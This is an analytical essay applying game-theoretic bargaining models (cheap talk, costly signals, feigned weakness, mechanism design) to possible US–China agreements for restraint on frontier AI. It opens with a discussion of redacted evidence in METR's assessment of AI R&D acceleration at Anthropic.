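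METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of what persuaded the evaluators. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

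Two versions of one Anthropic report show how much such editing can matter. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The public sentence left readers more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not false. In a separate review of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

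A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the basis of the redactions. In reply, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

If an American company will not show this material to the parliament of a friendly country, a Chinese negotiator can hardly expect to see it. American officials would face the same difficulty with Chinese laboratories. The theory also treats each state as a single player that knows its own strength, but here private companies hold that knowledge. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which suggests that American legislators had not seen it either. A government might therefore enter negotiations with only a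 rough idea of what its own developers could build, even if those developers understand their systems well.

### What China's leaders want

Counting a country's chips cannot show how strong its resolve is. In a bargain between Washington and Beijing, much of the uncertainty is about whether China's leaders are seeking superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or mainly want useful AI throughout their economy.

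Official plans favour the second interpretation. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should be self-reliant in AI and focus strongly on applications. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued that August, called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China's avoidance of the term "super intelligence" in the September agreement and Xi's calls for human control also fit this interpretation. Leaders with these priorities might give up frontier work for fairly little in return, provided they could keep deploying the AI they had.

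The other interpretation starts from Chinese companies' goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. Xi met Liang and other entrepreneurs in February 2025. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described general intelligence as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Beijing has not stopped either company. The drive for self-reliance in chips would help a superintelligence programme as much as it helps factories and hospitals, and leaders who wanted such a programme would have good reason to keep it quiet, because announcing it would invite tighter American export controls.

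The plans are probably better evidence of the leadership's priorities in 2025, because officials across China have to act on them. The companies' ambitions show what the leadership tolerates, which may differ from what it wants. But a government with no superintelligence programme can still ask for a lot in return for promising never to start one.

China is short of advanced chips, and American export controls make it difficult to tell whether it trains few frontier models because it doesn't want to train more or because it can't. If the United States lifted the controls and Chinese developers still devoted most of their new computing power to applications, that would be much stronger evidence of low resolve than anything in the official plans.

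## Why a party's own word tells the other side little

When a government is asked what it would accept for holding back its AI, its answer is what economists call cheap talk if the government gives up nothing by answering, the answer binds nobody and nobody can check it. European governments relied on statements of this kind in July 1914. As Fearon recounts, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it barely changed German leaders' beliefs, because they knew that Russia would gain by saying it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

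### Fearon's argument about announcements

In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand and state B either accepts it or fights. B knows what fighting would cost it, and A does not. Fearon then lets B speak first. B can announce anything it likes about which interests it would fight for. The argument runs as follows:

1. The announcement itself changes neither side's payoffs.
2. Every type of B prefers a smaller demand to a larger one, whatever fighting would cost it.
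3. If A demanded less after one announcement than after another, every type of B that might settle would make the announcement that brings the smaller demand.
4. A would then hear the same words from a B that dreads war and a B that does not, and would have no reason to reward them.

A therefore makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

Step 3 leaves out the types of B that would refuse both demands. They don't care what they announce, so they might well say something different. But if they alone made some announcement, A would know that its larger demand meant certain war and would ask for less. Fearon concedes that A's beliefs may still shift a little from one announcement to another. The shift is never enough to change what A demands, and the overall risk of war stays the same.

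The proof assumes that B has a finite number of types, which differ only in what fighting would cost them, and that A would have a single best demand if nobody spoke. It also assumes that A does not choose its demand at random, which Fearon suspected was always true but could not prove. The article applies the argument to hidden capability as well, which the proof does not cover. The main step still seems to hold there, since a B with a secretly strong army wants A to demand little just as much as a B with a weak army does.

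Economists have a similar result for ordinary trade. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study a seller and a buyer who each have private information and can talk before the seller posts a price. They prove that if only one good is for sale, talking cannot make either of them better off.

One example shows how a code can break down even when it would benefit both sides. The buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, and the seller's cost is either $40 or nothing. If they don't talk, the seller charges $50. The buyer proposes to say "B" if the good is worth $50 and "A" otherwise. The seller would still charge $50 after "B", but after "A" would charge $100 if the cost is $40 and $10 if it is nothing. If the buyer kept to this code, the seller's average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who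 values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and an average of $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this and ignores the message.

Paid restraint is the same kind of trade with the roles reversed, because the buyer names the price and the seller has the private information.

### What the paying state should offer

In the running example, the restraining state's option to develop is worth either 20 or 60, and its government will say 60 in both cases. Restraint is worth 80 to the paying state, which knows only the odds of each value. Suppose the paying state makes a single final offer, and the restraining state accepts any payment worth at least as much as its option.

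- If it offers 60, both types accept, and the paying state is left with 80 − 60 = 20.
- If it offers 20, only the type with the less valuable option accepts. The paying state is left with 60 when that happens, which is 0.6 × 60 = 36 on average.

An offer between 20 and 60 costs more than an offer of 20 and is no more likely to be accepted. The paying state therefore offers 20, and the talks fail 40 per cent of the time, although a deal was always worth making. Each failure loses a gain of 20, so the average loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The paying state bears all of it, averaging 36 instead of the 44 it would average if it knew which type it faced. An honest answer would be worth 8 to it on average, but it cannot get one by asking.

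Talks can also fail when there are more than two types. If the option could be worth anything from 20 to 60, with every value equally likely, an offer of y would succeed with probability (y − 20)/40. The paying state would maximize its average gain, (80 − y)(y − 20)/40, by offering 50, and talks would then fail a quarter of the time. Fearon similarly proves that if A's own costs of fighting are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

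The paying state's best offer changes when restraint is worth more to it. If restraint is worth 140, an offer of 60 leaves it with 80, while an offer of 20 leaves it with 0.6 × 120 = 72 on average. It therefore offers 60, and both types accept. A restraining state whose option is worth only 20 collects 40 more than it needed, so its bluff costs the paying state money but doesn't prevent a deal. The two offers are equally good when restraint is worth 120, and above that the paying state does better by offering 60.

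This suggests, though the basis is only an invented example, that hidden resolve will make talks fail when restraint is worth only moderately more to the paying state than the highest price the other side might hold out for, and the paying state thinks the other side would probably take less. A paying state that badly needs restraint would probably overpay instead.

The example also suggests that governments with little to give up would accept a low offer, while those with the most valuable programmes would refuse it. If the paying state also fears those programmes most, it will pay for the restraint it needs least, unless its fear is great enough to justify the higher offer from the start.

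### Parties that hide their strength

So far the party with the secret has always wanted to look tougher than it is, but governments also hide their strength and intentions. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

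Japan hid its military capability before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment.

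The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, later supplied a model. A challenger, which is either strong or weak, demands a share of a prize. The defender accepts or refuses. If it refuses, there will be a war, but the defender can first pay to arm itself. Slantchev leaves the values open. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, that fighting costs each side 10 and arming costs the defender 20, and that the challenger's chances of winning are these:

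| | If the defender has not armed | If the defender has armed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong challenger | 80% | 50% |
| Weak challenger | 30% | 20% |

Arming takes 30 points off a strong challenger's chances but only 10 off a weak one's, so it is worth its cost of 20 only against a strong one. With these numbers, the defender arms if it thinks the challenger is more likely to be strong than weak. The challenger therefore wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if there is going to be a war.

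Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the challenger is strong. In the equilibrium that Slantchev describes (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), a weak challenger always demands 65, and the defender accepts. A strong challenger also demands 65 two thirds of the time, passing for weak, and otherwise demands 80, which reveals its strength. The defender refuses the higher demand 37.5 per cent of the time, and then arms and fights. War against an armed defender is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the strong challenger, so demanding 80 brings it 0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 40 = 65 on average, the same as demanding 65. A weak challenger would average about 54 by demanding 80, because it would do so badly in the war.

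With other numbers, the strong challenger makes the modest demand only because the defender might refuse it. The challenger would rather fight than settle on those terms, and if the defender refuses, the challenger can fight an opponent that has not prepared.

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to carry the war into North Korea. They judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, largely because they saw no serious preparations for it. China had issued threats, but only through its own press and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. In late November, American commanders believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea along mountain roads. Those who had to march by day stood motionless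 whenever aircraft passed overhead, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. The United Nations offensive that began on 24 November met a mass counter-attack.

Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because an open show of force might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev answers that a show of force might also have failed, and American pilots would then have known where to find the Chinese army.

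The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Slantchev built the model to explain this case. Slantchev also allows that by November China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China had little to gain by revealing its strength, and ordinary military caution would explain the secrecy.

### When an AI programme would play itself down

Slantchev argues that the same logic applies wherever a threat might provoke a response that makes the threat less effective. Slantchev does not discuss AI, but a strong AI programme could be in this position. A rival that learned of it might sabotage it, steal its models or cut off its supply of chips. The rival would have little reason to do this to a weak programme.

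A government with a strong programme could exaggerate its resolve and understate its capability, insisting that it will never give up AI cheaply and that its models are nothing to worry about. But a paying state that believed the second claim would see little reason to pay. Understating capability therefore lowers the price if there is a deal, and helps mainly if the talks collapse. A government that expected the talks to succeed would have more reason to boast about its models.

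Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that a strong party feigns weakness less often the more it stands to gain from an unprepared opponent, because an opponent in that much danger prepares just in case. Feints are more common when preparing is expensive. For AI, this suggests that playing down a programme's strength would give little protection against measures a rival would take on mere suspicion, such as chip controls and espionage, which is probably cheap enough to qualify. It would be more useful against a physical attack on data centres, which a rival would risk only if convinced that the programme was formidable.

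A state paying for restraint cannot treat a modest public record as proof of a weak programme, just as the Americans should not have relied on the absence of visible preparations in 1950. The possibility of feints makes a party's word even less useful than Fearon's argument implies, because the listener no longer knows whether the party is overstating or understating its strength.

### When talk does inform

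Cheap talk is believable when the speaker would be worse off if the listener believed a lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, whose employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. If she would like to exaggerate a little but dreads a job far beyond her, a rough claim about her ability can be credible even though a precise one would not be.

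A bargain over price alone is like the case of the well-paid job, because the restraining state wants the paying state to believe the higher value whether or not it is true. In real negotiations, though, exaggerating sometimes hurts the party that does it.

A party that pretends not to need a deal may lose the chance of one. Farrell and Gibbons (1988), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, used this to show that talk can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously. Admitting interest weakens a party's bargaining position on price but makes the talks more likely to go ahead, and a party with a lot to gain from a deal may find that worthwhile. This can't happen in Fearon's model, because A makes its demand whether or not B sounds interested.

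Online sellers seem to make the same trade-off. Backus, Blake and Tadelis, in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show they would accept less for a quick sale. A government that announced it was open to limits on its AI might similarly show that it wanted talks without showing what it would accept.

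Talk can also be informative when the parties bargain over more than one issue. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos". Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, explains why such remarks are credible. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up some chance of getting what it wants there, which makes its insistence on the other issue easier to believe.

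In Trager's example, a state gets 50 if it wins both issues peacefully and 20 if it goes to war. Losing an issue lowers its peaceful payoff by 35 if it cares about that issue and by 5 if it doesn't. Suppose it cares only about the first issue. If it says so, the other side concedes that issue and keeps the second, so the state gets 50 − 5 = 45. If it claims to care about both, the other side concedes both with a probability of 64 per cent and otherwise concedes neither, which means war. Lying has an expected payoff of 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2, so the state does better by being honest.

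Even here, a state that would fight over neither issue lies by claiming to care about both. The claim is still informative. After hearing it, the other side puts the chance that the state will fight unless it gets both at 69 per cent, up from 36.

The result depends on the other side being reasonably likely to stand firm. If it would probably give way on everything, exaggerating becomes worthwhile again and talk becomes less informative. Talk also fails if each side sees any offer to compromise as a sign of weakness, because then nobody makes such an offer and nobody finds out that the belief was wrong. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion about trade, where talk can create value once several goods are for sale.

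Negotiators could use this in talks about AI, though this is an inference. A Chinese government that mainly wanted AI throughout its economy could say it would accept limits on training frontier models but not on deploying existing ones. A government secretly set on superintelligence would hesitate to say the same, because a deal on those terms would deny it what it most wanted. The statement would therefore be some evidence of the government's priorities, provided it expected to have to keep the deal, since a government that planned to cheat could make the statement without giving anything up.

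A party may also stay honest to protect its reputation. Fearon accepts that talk may become credible if the same parties expect to face each other repeatedly in similar disputes. Trager describes an example from the political scientist Anne Sartori, in which President Johnson distinguished in 1968 between American interests in Berlin and in Czechoslovakia. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and made its commitment to Berlin harder to believe.

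But concern for reputation can also make a party more stubborn. Fearon notes that a government may choose war over a compromise if it fears that other states would see the compromise as a sign of weakness. A state that expected several offers for its restraint might likewise turn down a fair one to keep its price high.

Reputation would probably do little to stop states from bluffing about the value of their AI programmes, because a state gets a reputation for bluffing only if someone discovers the bluff. If a state accepts payment for restraint and keeps its promise, nobody sees what the programme would have achieved. A state that demanded 60 to give up an option worth 20 would probably never be found out.

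## Actions that can make a claim believable

A government that cannot prove its claim with words can try to prove it with an action. The action is informative only if a government of another type would not have taken it. Economists call it a costly signal when it meets two conditions:

- The type that sends it honestly must gain more from being believed than the action costs.
- A type that might imitate it must gain less from being believed than the action would cost.

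A large expense is evidence for a claim only if someone making the claim falsely would not find it worthwhile. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. A degree can then be evidence of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people don't find it worth the effort.

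Fearon lists five common ways for states to back their announcements with a sacrifice or risk. They can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliance treaties, support troops abroad, or ensure that their leaders would suffer at home if the announcement proved false.

### Paying now or paying for backing down

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorts actions that can make a claim believable into two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they spend something upfront that they cannot recover, such as the money to mobilise troops. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them if they later back down, such as making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the idea of tying hands to Schelling, who was studying how the United States could credibly threaten war over its distant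 commitments.

Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, because they then lose nothing if the opponent gives way, whereas a sunk cost is lost in any case. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, since a leader whose opponent stands firm can no longer back down without a significant penalty. Fearon is puzzled that real leaders sometimes bluff.

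Later experiments tested whether people read these signals as the theory assumes. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not give way as the senders expected. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) gives the theory more support. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament thought a country was, and they affected the public's judgments too.

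Tied hands also work only if the other side notices them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that objects to a US military base in a neighboring country. When its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the leader's own people approved than when the leader made no threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected government (27.1), although many political scientists had expected elected leaders to suffer more at home for backing down. If American officials reason in the same way, they could find a public vow by China's leaders as believable as one by a democracy. But officials may reason differently, since Takei and colleagues cite historical studies in which Khrushchev appears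 to have given little thought to how backing down would hurt Kennedy at home in 1962.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs are fixed payments that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender recovers them by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that buys weapons before a war has less to pay if it fights.

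Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk at the start | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
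| Paid only on backing down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Paid later in instalments | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Recovered by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than one with no cost. Fearon had suspected this, because a small signal may suggest that the sender can't bear the cost of a bigger one. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. The respondents were judging one-sentence descriptions of unnamed countries, so their ratings are a better guide to how people reason about costs in general than to how a foreign ministry would judge a rival. The last row is still the most relevant to AI, because a data centre repays its owner only if the owner goes on to use it.

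### Why spending money would not separate the types

In the running example, the restraining state's option to develop frontier AI is worth either 60 (the high type) or 20 (the low type). Suppose the paying state would pay 70 to a state it believed to be the high type and 45 to any other. These payments are invented, like the rest of the example.

- The low type can have 45 without any signal, so being believed would bring it an extra 70 − 45 = 25. To keep it from imitating, the signal must cost it at least 25.
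- The high type would refuse 45 and keep its option, so being believed would bring it only 70 − 60 = 10. The signal must cost it at most 10.

An expense that is the same for both types cannot meet both conditions. If the high type spent 8 to prove its type, the low type would spend 8 too. If the signal cost 25, the high type would not send it.

Other payments would not help. Suppose a state that the other side believes to be the high type is paid H, and any other state is paid L. The low type gains H − L from being believed to be the high type. If L is below 60, the high type would refuse it, so it gains only H − 60 from being believed. If L is 60 or more, both types would accept it, and both gain H − L. The low type therefore always gains at least as much as the high type, and will match any expense that the high type is willing to bear.

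In a dispute over territory, spending can show how much a state values a province, because a state that values it more gains more by getting it and will pay more to be believed. Paid restraint reverses the incentive. The state that least values what it would give up is the most eager to be paid, so a government that deliberately wasted money to obtain the payment would show mainly that it wanted the payment.

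The high type also has a reason to signal only if the paying state will share some of the gain. If the paying state could make a single final offer, it would offer a proven high type exactly 60, so the high type would gain nothing from the proof and would not spend anything on it.

### Risking the deal

If the talks collapse, however, the high type still has an option worth 60, while the low type has one worth 20. The low type therefore stands to lose more from an action that puts the agreement at risk.

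Suppose that a state claiming to be the high type gets 70 with probability q, and otherwise gets no deal. A low type that makes the claim receives 70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q on average. It does at least as well by taking a certain 45 if 20 + 50q is no more than 45, so q can be at most 0.5. The high type receives 60 + 10q on average from making the claim, which is more than the 60 it gets without a deal if q is above zero, so it makes the claim.

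If such claims lead to agreement half the time, both types can be honest. But talks with the high type then fail half the time, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of all talks. Each failure loses a joint gain of 20, so the average loss is 4. The average loss is 8 when the paying state makes its best single offer of 20, because the high type always refuses it. However, the paying state does better with the single offer, which leaves it with an average of 36. When both types are honest, it keeps 35 from each deal with the low type and 10 from each deal with the high type, an average of 0.6 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 23.

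Fearon makes the same argument about war. A signal of resolve must be one that a less resolved state might not want to send, and actions that create a real danger of war easily meet this condition. A rational state may therefore run that danger on purpose to show that it would fight if it did not get good terms. Costly signals do not remove the risk of war by miscalculation, and may increase it.

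Jeffrey Banks proved a general version in 1990. As Slantchev (2005) summarises it in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, the more the party with private information expects to gain from war, the better the settlement it gets and the greater the risk of war it runs. The running example fits this pattern because the high type gets better offers than the low type but often ends up with no deal.

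The risk that the talks will fail also has to be real. Once the paying state believes the claim, it would rather pay 70 and keep a gain of 10 than let the talks fail. If the low type could count on that, it would make the claim too. The risk could come from outside the talks, for instance from a legislature that rejects many expensive agreements, and a long enough delay could have a similar effect. Alternatively, the high type could demand the full 80. The paying state would then gain nothing by agreeing, so it would lose nothing by refusing. To deter the low type, it would have to agree no more than 25/60 of the time, or about 42 per cent.

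Tying hands instead changes which payments a state will accept. Suppose the restraining state's leaders publicly vow never to give up frontier AI for less than 60, and would lose 40 in domestic support by breaking the vow. A low type that then accepted 45 would be left with 5. It would refuse any payment below 60, because accepting would leave it with less than the 20 its option is worth. Either type would be willing to make the vow, so the paying state would learn nothing about which type it faced, but it would have to pay either one at least 60. If the paying state's leaders had also vowed never to pay that much, the talks would fail even though each government believed the other.

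### Building data centres

In Slantchev's model, mobilising troops combines several of these effects. The state spends money it will not get back, but it also improves its chance of winning. This makes fighting more attractive to the state, which ties its hands, and less attractive to its opponent. Earlier models of crises had mostly treated each side's chance of winning as fixed.

In the model, a defender holds a territory that a challenger may want. Only the challenger knows how much the territory is worth to it, and the defender considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The defender chooses how much to spend on its forces. The challenger sees this and either stays out or spends on forces of its own. If the challenger spends, the defender gives up the territory or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or attacks. Each side's chance of winning a fight is roughly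 its share of the total spending.

Slantchev works through two cases in which the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and fighting would cost it 0.2.

- **Fighting is expensive for the challenger, at 0.35.** The defender spends only 0.07. Any challenger that values the territory at more than 0.33 spends 0.33, and the defender gives up. Those that value it at less than 0.42 are bluffing and would have backed down. The defender knows that there is a 13 per cent chance of a bluff, but finding out is too dangerous, because the challenger's forces are real.
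- **Fighting is cheap for the challenger, at 0.01.** The defender spends 0.25. Challengers that value the territory at less than 0.36 stay out, and those that value it at 0.55 or more spend 0.50 and get it without a fight. The ones in between spend less and go to war, which happens 19 per cent of the time.

In the second case, war can occur even though neither side is still uncertain. The defender has learned from the challenger's spending exactly how much the challenger values the territory, but both have armed so heavily that neither will give way. The case also departs from Banks's pattern, because the challengers that value the territory most avoid war by spending more.

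Evidence from real crises suggests that the military effect matters more than the political one. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* found that mobilisation makes threats more effective, probably because it shifts the local balance of power. Belief alone may not achieve much. *A Model of Military Threats*, a later chapter by Slantchev, cites a 1984 study of seventy-seven crises. Targets seemed to believe 69.5 per cent of the threats against them, but credible communication was only weakly related to success.

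A state that builds data centres to show its commitment to frontier AI is in a similar position, though this comparison is an inference. The buildings and chips cost money, and they also strengthen the programme that the other side would be paying to stop.

Suppose that a data centre costs 10. It raises the high type's option from 60 to 70 but adds nothing to the low type's, because the low type has no good use for it. A deal would close the data centre without refunding its cost. If the talks fail, the high type has lost nothing by building and the low type has lost 10. But if the paying state were certain to respond to building with, say, 75, halfway between 70 and 80, the low type would build too, and building would not distinguish the two types. The low type would be left with 75 − 10 = 65, well above the 45 it could have had honestly.

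The data centre therefore separates the types only if the talks might still fail. The low type would average 75q + 20(1 − q) − 10 = 10 + 55q by building, so it stays honest if q is at most 35/55, or about 64 per cent. Talks with the high type can now succeed 64 per cent of the time, up from 50. But each success is worth only 80 − 70 = 10 to the two governments together, because half of the original gain of 20 was spent on a data centre that the deal will close, so their average gain from talks with the high type falls from 10 to about 6.4.

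This assumes that restraint is still worth 80 to the paying state. A new data centre might alarm that state enough to raise the figure, which would widen the bargaining range again. The restraining state would then collect a higher payment because it had made itself more dangerous, and other governments might copy it.

A state could avoid the problem by spending money on something useless, but states hardly ever do. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (Altman and Quek, 2024) reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. States generally prefer to spend on improving their chances in a war or on paying some of its costs in advance. Spending on an AI programme would presumably follow the same pattern.

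A bigger build-up does not always mean stronger resolve, either. Slantchev's chapter describes a state that values a prize at 12 and faces a fight that would cost each side 10. Forces costing 0.79 would make its opponent yield, if the opponent believed the state would fight. But the state values the prize too little to be willing to fight until it has spent 7 on forces. Its opponent would not believe a smaller effort, so the state has to spend almost nine times what would otherwise be enough.

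### The AI investment announcements of 2025 and 2026

Companies have announced large AI investments since January 2025. That month, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle said at the White House that they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American AI infrastructure through the Stargate project. In February, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. A year later, Amazon told investors that it expected to invest about $200 billion across all its businesses in 2026.

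These announcements are weak evidence of what either country would accept in exchange for restraint. Companies can shrink or postpone spending planned over several years, so it is not yet a sunk cost. Completed data centres are stronger evidence, but they would signal resolve only if a country that cared little about frontier AI would not have built them, and such a country probably would have. Cloud companies build data centres to serve paying customers, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. China's plan to put AI agents and smart devices throughout its economy would also require a great deal of computing power, even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence.

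Much of this capacity would also keep its value under a deal. If an agreement banned only the training of more advanced models, the owners could keep running existing models and rent out the remaining capacity. A state would then give up little by signing, so its data centres would be weak evidence of how high a price it would demand.

Competition and the hope of profit explain most of the spending on AI infrastructure better than signalling does. Companies decided on it mainly for their own shareholders, and neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have offered the other a payment for restraint that the spending could have increased. The White House did host the Stargate announcement, but presidents have reasons to celebrate domestic investment that are unrelated to China. The announcements are better evidence of capability, because a country could use the chips it has installed for frontier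 training.

Even if negotiations over restraint began, a government's new data centres would not clearly show how much it valued frontier AI. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, points out that mobilisation is valuable partly because it leaves a state better prepared if deterrence fails. A government that doubted the talks would succeed would likewise want to keep building, however much or little it valued the technology. Turning down a generous offer of chips or money would reveal more, because a state that placed little value on frontier AI would find that offer much harder to refuse.

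## Whether any negotiating procedure can guarantee agreement

Talks sometimes fail in most of the examples so far, but each example used a particular way of negotiating. A better procedure, with sealed bids, an arbitrator or many rounds of counter-offers, might always produce a deal when there is one that both sides would accept. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what any procedure could achieve, including procedures nobody has thought of yet. Its assumptions are that a party will stay out of a procedure that leaves it worse off than no deal, and that it will lie whenever lying benefits it.

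Economists cannot check every negotiating procedure one by one, so they use a shortcut called the revelation principle. Any procedure can be replaced by a referee who privately asks each party its type and then plays the strategy that a party of that type would have followed in the original procedure. A party has no reason to lie to the referee, because if lying helped, it would already have played differently in the original procedure. Any result that bargaining can produce can therefore also come from a procedure in which the parties honestly report their types. If no such procedure guarantees agreement, no procedure does.

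### One secret and a fixed price

Private information on one side need not prevent agreement. In the running example, the restraining state's option is worth 20 or 60 and restraint is worth 80 to the paying state, so both states would accept any fixed price from 60 to 80. The price doesn't depend on what the restraining state says its option is worth, so that state gains nothing by lying.

So a procedure that guarantees agreement exists, but the paying state would not choose it. A fixed price leaves it with at most 20, while making a final offer of 20 and risking rejection leaves it with 36 on average.

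### When both values are hidden

The paying state may have a secret too, since only its own government knows how much it fears the other side's AI. Suppose that restraint is worth 80 to it with a probability of 0.9 and only 40 otherwise (these numbers are also invented). A deal is now worth making unless the option is worth 60 and restraint only 40. A procedure that completed every worthwhile deal would have to make honesty pay for both sides:

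- A restraining state whose option is worth 20 could claim 60. It would then get a deal 90 per cent of the time, at a price averaging at least 60, because a state that really had an option worth 60 would otherwise stay out. Lying would bring it at least 0.9 × 40 = 36, so honesty must bring it as much.
- A paying state that values restraint at 80 could claim 40. It would then get a deal 60 per cent of the time and pay no more than 40 on average. Lying would bring it at least 0.6 × 40 = 24.

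The two sides must therefore receive at least 0.6 × 36 + 0.9 × 24 = 43.2 between them on average. But completing every worthwhile deal produces only 0.54 × 60 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.36 × 20 = 40.8 on average. Under any procedure, some worthwhile deals must therefore fail unless an outsider contributes at least the missing 2.4 on average.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result. As Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade between one seller and one buyer if:

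- each knows only its own value for the good, and the two values are independent;
- every value within each party's range is possible;
- the two ranges overlap;
- both are risk-neutral and free to stay out; and
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

The impossibility result requires that every value be possible. When each party has only two possible values, the result depends on the numbers. If restraint were equally likely to be worth 40 or 80, inducing honesty would cost 24 and the deals would produce 28, so a suitable procedure would exist. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar exception, in which a fixed price of 2 works for a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. They add that even a small chance of values in between would make full efficiency impossible again.

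In their main example, the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer values the good more than the seller half of the time. If all those trades went through, the average gain would be 1/6, counting the other cases as zero. The best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of what is possible. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but the loss is smaller than that because they are the trades with the least to gain.

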